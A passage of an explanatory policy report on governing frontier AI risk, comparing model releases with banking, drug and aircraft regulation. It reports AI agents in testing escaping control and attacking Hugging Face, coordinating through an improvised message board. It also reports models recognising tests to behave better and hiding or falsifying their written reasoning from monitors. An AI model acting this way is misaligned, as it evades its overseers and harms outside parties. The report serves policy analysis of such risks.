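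SB 53 mainly requires a developer to follow its own safety plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low standard because a company can choose its plan and change it. OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute by openly weakening the rule before it released the model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer can also be liable for harm regardless of its framework. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

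California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is a danger or harm to the community, such as pollution. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and tested models in an environment they could escape, even though it knew the models were dangerous. It states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The defendants include the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release.

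According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added since July. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

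Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is also asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A defendant would owe up to $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, or up to $2.5 billion if a court counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

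Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using an improvised message board weeks earlier, and such a warning from risk staff can help prove in court that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. Florida's Attorney General sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, alleging that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Executives who expect such suits have reason to act on warnings, but also to prefer that nobody writes them down.

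### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until it dismissed him in 2004. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, he said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He compared his job to trying to slow an oil tanker from a rowing boat. By the time he gave this evidence, HBOS had needed a government rescue and Lloyds had taken it over.

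HBOS said it had dismissed Moore for other reasons. The accounting firm KPMG investigated at the bank's request and rejected his main claims. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, accepted that the investigation had been proper. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had judged a complaint against its own client. Moore had settled his legal claim on terms that required silence, which he broke to give evidence. James Crosby, who had dismissed him, resigned as the regulator's deputy chairman the next day and denied the allegations.

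A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that HBOS's central risk staff had low status compared with the business divisions, which supports Moore's account of his position. The bank's collapse doesn't prove he was right about everything, because his team had concentrated on how HBOS sold products to ordinary customers, while its largest losses came from lending to companies.

Modern rules would have only partly helped Moore. The Basel Committee's rule on dismissals would not have covered him, because it applies to the chief risk officer and he was not the bank's most senior risk executive. But the committee also wants banks to let any employee raise serious concerns with the supervisor in confidence, and boards to protect those who do from reprisals. Those protections might have given him a better hearing while the bank could still change course.

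### AI employees who speak out

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, even though he believed he was giving up shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their equity.

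In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to allow anonymous reports to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to accept public warnings from staff if those channels failed. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to the authorities.

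SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which covers much of a developer's risk function. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. Reports can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell directors about the reports at least quarterly.

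The tester in the filter dispute could therefore go to the attorney general without first proving that the company had broken its framework. But the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, and three useful answers in 50 attempts might not be enough. The state would also be unlikely to act within six days.

If a developer dismisses someone who made a protected report, the employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. These burdens of proof matter when the two sides give conflicting reasons for a dismissal, as OpenAI and its former staff did over dismissals in 2026.

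The employees who told Axios about their companies' strongest models may have had little protection under California's SB 53, because talking to a journalist does not count as reporting to the authorities. The law's special rules also do not cover product staff who notice a danger outside their own job, although general California law protects employees who report illegal conduct. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

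Public statements can help regulators even when they don't reveal a specific offence. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### The paperwork objection

Legal duties can lead a company to spend its effort on proving that it was careful. In Britain, some banks told the government that yearly certification had required thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. An AI developer could do the same, with fewer experts to spare. For example, its specialists in biological weapons might spend a month writing reports for three governments instead of testing the filter.

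Lawyers might also advise a developer to write a vaguer framework, because a vague promise is harder to break. They might ask staff to raise objections by phone instead of email. The company would then look more compliant, but its risk staff would have fewer clear rules to cite and less proof that anyone had heard their objections.

Some paperwork is worth the burden. Investigators could reconstruct the failures at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse largely because people had put their warnings and replies in writing. Britain's reforms mainly target certificates and approvals, and leave each senior manager's responsibility in place. Hickman and Brener's interviews give some support to that choice, since the benefits people described came from knowing who was responsible and recording why they made decisions.

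Regulators can also check the safeguards directly. The strictest AI security model that Mitch and colleagues outline includes tests in which government experts try to break into a developer's systems, so the result doesn't depend on how well the company writes its reports.

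## How a model release differs from a loan, a drug or an aircraft

In the United States and Europe, an AI developer doesn't need a regulator's permission to release a model. An airline, by contrast, can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has certified it, and a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the trial results. AI would come closer to aviation and medicine if government experts tested a developer's safeguards before every launch. The table compares a model release with four older kinds of risky decision.

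| | Large trade | Mortgage | New drug | New aircraft type | Model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss history | Decades of daily prices, but few crises | Repayment records of many earlier borrowers | Trials of the drug, often in a few thousand people | Failure rates of parts and reports on past crashes | A few years of incidents, very few of them severe |
| Who bears the loss | Mainly the bank and its shareholders, but taxpayers in some crises | The borrower, and the bank or whoever buys the loan | Patients, and the maker if they sue | Passengers and crew, then the maker, airlines and insurers | Users and strangers, and the developer in part |
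| Can anyone reverse it? | Usually, by selling, perhaps at a large loss | The bank can sell the loan but can't cancel it while the borrower pays | The maker or regulator can withdraw the drug | The regulator can ground the fleet | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights |
| Who must approve it | The desk within its limits, more senior staff above them | A loan officer, plus a risk manager for riskier loans at some banks | A government regulator | A government regulator | The developer's own managers |
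| After approval | Daily valuation against limits | Missed payments give early warning | Reports of side effects and further studies | Inspections, incident reports and compulsory repairs | Monitoring, frequent updates and some incident reports |

### Limits without a loss record

A bank can limit its trading desk's bond holdings because it knows how the prices of similar bonds have moved in the past. Aviation has enough experience to work with much smaller probabilities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the FAA, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Under FAA guidance from 1988, which Campos and colleagues cite, a failure that would cause a crash should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

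Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup is equally reliable, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This estimate is too optimistic if a single fault, such as dirty fuel, can stop both pumps, but engineers at least have long records of how pumps fail.

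An AI model doesn't have parts with known failure rates, so researchers have begun to break the path to harm into steps. In one method that Ziosi and colleagues describe, analysts choose a typical attack, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and use a model's test scores to estimate how much the model would help an attacker.

Suppose criminals attack 10,000 small firms a year with ransomware and succeed against 1% of them, at a cost of $200,000 each. The total loss is $20 million. If a new model let the criminals attack twice as many firms and succeed twice as often, the loss would rise to $80 million. But if the effect on each step could be anything from no change to a fourfold increase, the loss would be between $20 million and $320 million. A calculation like this can show which step most needs a safeguard, but the range is too wide for a board to determine whether the model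 fits within a limit of $100 million.

For other dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system, analysts have no relevant record and must rely on expert judgement. Most developers avoid calculating risk by using capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do instead of how much harm it is likely to cause. A threshold is easier to test, but it doesn't measure how much risk the board has accepted. Stelling and colleagues therefore looked for an explicit maximum level of risk in each area when they scored developers' frameworks. The European Union's code of practice also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and failed safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit this margin.

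A new drug also starts without a track record. Its maker has to create one through trials before selling the drug. An AI developer could do the same for the most serious dangers, but Anthropic's laboratory trial on biology shows why this is hard, since more powerful models arrived before such a study could finish.

### Harm and benefit outside the company

To judge a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration combines the chance of a malfunction, the chance that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If one device in 10,000 malfunctions, one malfunction in 20 causes an injury and 400,000 patients have the device, the agency can expect two injuries. This calculation counts only patients who have the device, whereas the victims of an AI model may never have used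 it, and a single malicious customer could harm thousands of them.

Developers are unlikely to pay the full social cost of such harm, as the legal scholar Kolt (2024) argued. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million in profit and its users $200 million in lost benefits, but would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm. On average, the delay prevents $500 million of harm at a cost of $300 million, so society gains $200 million. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through damages, fines and lost customers, the delay saves it $50 million and costs it $100 million, so it releases the model without delay.

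A developer that had to pay for all the harm could make the opposite mistake. If the chance of the accident were 0.4%, the delay would prevent only $200 million of expected harm and still cost $300 million, so society would do better with an immediate launch. The developer would wait anyway, because waiting would save it $200 million and cost it only $100 million, with the rest of the cost falling on its users. In this example, the developer makes the right choice at every level of risk only if it bears a third of the harm, because it also bears a third of the cost of delay.

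No court or regulator could set a developer's share that exactly. A company worth $20 billion can't pay for $50 billion of harm, so others will always bear part of the harm from very large accidents. This calculation still gives reason to doubt both a developer that counts only its own losses and a critic who ignores what users lose by waiting. Drug regulators have the same problem, because patients can die while waiting for a good medicine.

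Companies in other industries have long neglected safety while outsiders bore the cost of accidents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the examples of American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, where this continued until regulation shifted the cost to the companies. They explain that holding companies responsible works better when a product's harm is easy to establish. Investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does.

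They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If a developer's agents break into another company, they may leave records that lead back to the developer. If someone plans a biological attack with a chatbot's help, investigators might never learn which chatbot it was, and the developer could then bear almost none of the harm.

A bank's risk function mainly protects the bank. If an AI developer's risk function did the same, it would value the delay in the example at $50 million, and the board would have no reason to wait. The risk staff need to report the full $500 million, along with the users' $200 million. They would then be asking the directors to spend the company's money on strangers, which is a harder request than a bank's risk manager usually has to make.

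### What a developer can take back

A hosted model is one of the easiest products to withdraw. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, while American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model becomes one of the hardest products to withdraw, because the developer can't delete other people's copies. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further and remove its safeguards.

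Suppose a flaw causes $10 million of harm a day. If the developer hosts the model, notices the flaw after five days and needs one more to withdraw it, the harm comes to $60 million. If the developer has published the weights, the harm exceeds $3.6 billion after a year, unless people choose to stop using that version. A board could reasonably demand much more proof before publishing weights than before a hosted release.

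This advantage depends on noticing the harm. If the developer in the example took 100 days to find the flaw, it would withdraw the model only after $1 billion of damage. Withdrawal also can't take back dangerous instructions that a user has copied, and it becomes more expensive as customers build the model into their own products. If thieves steal the weights of a hosted model, its developer is in much the same position as one that published them.

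Publishing weights also has benefits. OpenAI (2026) reports that when its agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security staff used their own open-source models to reconstruct what had happened. The extra danger from publishing a particular model may also shrink with time. In August 2026, OpenAI expected that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities behind the attack. That weakens the case for keeping old weights private indefinitely, but developers still have reason to wait while defenders repair their systems.

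### An approval that goes out of date

The search for a drug's harms continues after approval, because trials are too small to find rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about one person in 1,000 will have it. Among a million patients, several hundred could still have the reaction. In 2004 the American company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had been on the market for five years, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

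AI models also need monitoring after release. But a pill made today has the same chemistry as one made five years ago, so each year of use adds evidence about the same product. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days. The company can learn something about the second model from evidence about the first, but it can't assume the two will fail in the same ways.

Reviewing each update separately can also hide a gradual decline in safety. If a company accepts any update that is no more than 5% riskier than the version before, ten updates could raise the risk by 63%. Comparing every version with a fixed standard prevents this. Aviation has a related problem, since manufacturers often certify a new aircraft as a change to an old one. The 737 MAX, for example, was certified as a variant of a 1960s design.

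An unchanged model can become more dangerous after release because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, users may give it more computing power, more attempts or better tools than testers did. After release, a developer needs to know which businesses use its model, what their customers do with it and what harm follows. It can see the requests that reach its own computers, but it usually can't see whether a criminal carried out a plan made with the model's help. Companies share much of the other information voluntarily and in inconsistent forms.

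Doctors also prescribe approved drugs for conditions the trials didn't cover, so unexpected uses aren't unique to AI. But a blood pressure drug has far fewer possible uses than a model that can write software, and patients usually need a prescription to get the drug.

### Danger before the release decision

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were looking for a way to pass the test, and nobody was deciding at the time whether to release the main model involved. About 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which reported on an investigation by METR.

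The model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI said was "never intended for public release". Even a perfect pre-release review would not have prevented the attack, because the model was never going to undergo one.

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had also tested them without some of the protections that its customers' models had. This made the test more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI later found that using public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make attempts to break into its infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in this kind of test.

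Tests in other industries can also be dangerous, and test pilots and drug-trial volunteers have died. But drug and aircraft regulators are involved before testing as well as before sale. An American drug company must submit its plans to the regulator before it first gives a new drug to people, and an aircraft maker needs permission to fly a prototype. Ziosi and colleagues cite a proposal to base similar rules for AI on those for research on nuclear reactors, dangerous pathogens and new medical devices.

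Companies may use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The laws in California and New York and the European code of practice all address this use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear. A company could describe a model that does real work as a research project. The paper also says that internal use comes "upstream" of release. If a developer's best model helps design the next one, a decision about internal use can determine what the company later sells and how soon, even though customers don't see that decision.

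Developers have begun to make some decisions earlier. Since July, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules about who may stop a training run or a test and who may approve restarting it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. The product team has no finished model to sell at that stage, which makes a delay easier to justify to the revenue unit. But the risk staff also have nothing to test, which makes their case harder because they must base it on what earlier models did.

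### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test, whereas an aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. In 1,000 tests, it will fail about once instead of ten times, so the estimated failure rate will be 0.1%. Running 10,000 tests would reduce the random error in that estimate, but it would still be about ten times too low.

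In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary journeys. Volkswagen's engineers designed the deception, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it.

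Developers can copy the remedy by making tests more realistic and watching what models do in real use. They have also relied on reading the model's written reasoning, but researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. The researchers are anonymous and the article gives no figures on how often this happens, but OpenAI's published findings on Astra's control over its written reasoning make the concern credible.

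### Is AI risk ordinary enough for established methods?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made one of the fullest cases for treating AI like other technologies. They expected organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it had done well in less important ones. They also argued that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. If they are right, a developer's release decision is one safeguard among many, and its risk function doesn't have to prevent every misuse on its own.

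The attack on Hugging Face weakened part of this argument. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the attack, and OpenAI's finding about the monitor it failed to run supports this view. But they don't consider control solved, and they want more research and better organisation inside the companies to keep up with more capable agents.

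Kapoor and Narayanan also see the attack as evidence that bad behaviour becomes visible while the harm is still small. That was true in July, but it is less reassuring about later models. Even though the agents were clumsy, OpenAI only began stopping the tests on July 19, more than nine weeks after the agents first used an improvised message board on May 12.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that got loose in 1988 and disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet. The United States announced a computer emergency team within weeks, but a wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The commentary argues that governments should prepare to respond to accidents in the same way, instead of banning whole categories of experiment. It takes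 the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought some failures were inevitable in complex systems however well people managed them.

Better emergency teams would help against hacking, because engineers can disconnect and repair computers, but they would help much less if a model contributed to the release of a dangerous virus. The July attack is also a poor example of an inevitable accident, since OpenAI could have run the monitor it already had. As the commentary acknowledges, Perrow himself concluded that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies.

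Supporters of borrowing from other industries disagree about which ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends finance for risks that change quickly, cybersecurity for risks that involve an adversary, and environmental regulation for harm to society. It describes nuclear power as a poor model because its technology changes slowly, but Campos and colleagues took much of their proposal from nuclear power and aviation.

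The disagreement is smaller if we consider each tool separately. A rule that someone other than the project leader must approve a dangerous test works however fast development moves, but a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires a stable design and good data.

| Tool | Where companies use it | What an AI developer would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each risk, with regular joint meetings | Banking | Little, provided the owners also look for dangers that combine two abilities |
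| Internal and external audit | Large companies in many industries | Faster reviews, and auditors who can test models |
| Permission before dangerous tests | Drug trials and reactor research | A rule for when an unfinished model needs permission |
| Monitoring after approval | Drugs and aircraft | Data from businesses that build on the model, and a new review after major updates |
| Recall | Drugs, cars and aircraft | Little for hosted models, but more proof before publishing weights |
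| Numerical limits | Trading and aviation | Wide ranges and safety margins instead of measured frequencies |

Safety cases, the written arguments that Google DeepMind requires for some models, are harder to transfer than most of these tools. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers designed them for mature systems, and that they are less useful when the dangers are numerous or poorly understood. A developer can argue convincingly about every danger it has thought of and still miss a serious one. A safety case for a model should therefore include the conditions under which it expires. For example, if the developer tested a model without internet access, the approval should lapse when a product team wants to connect it.
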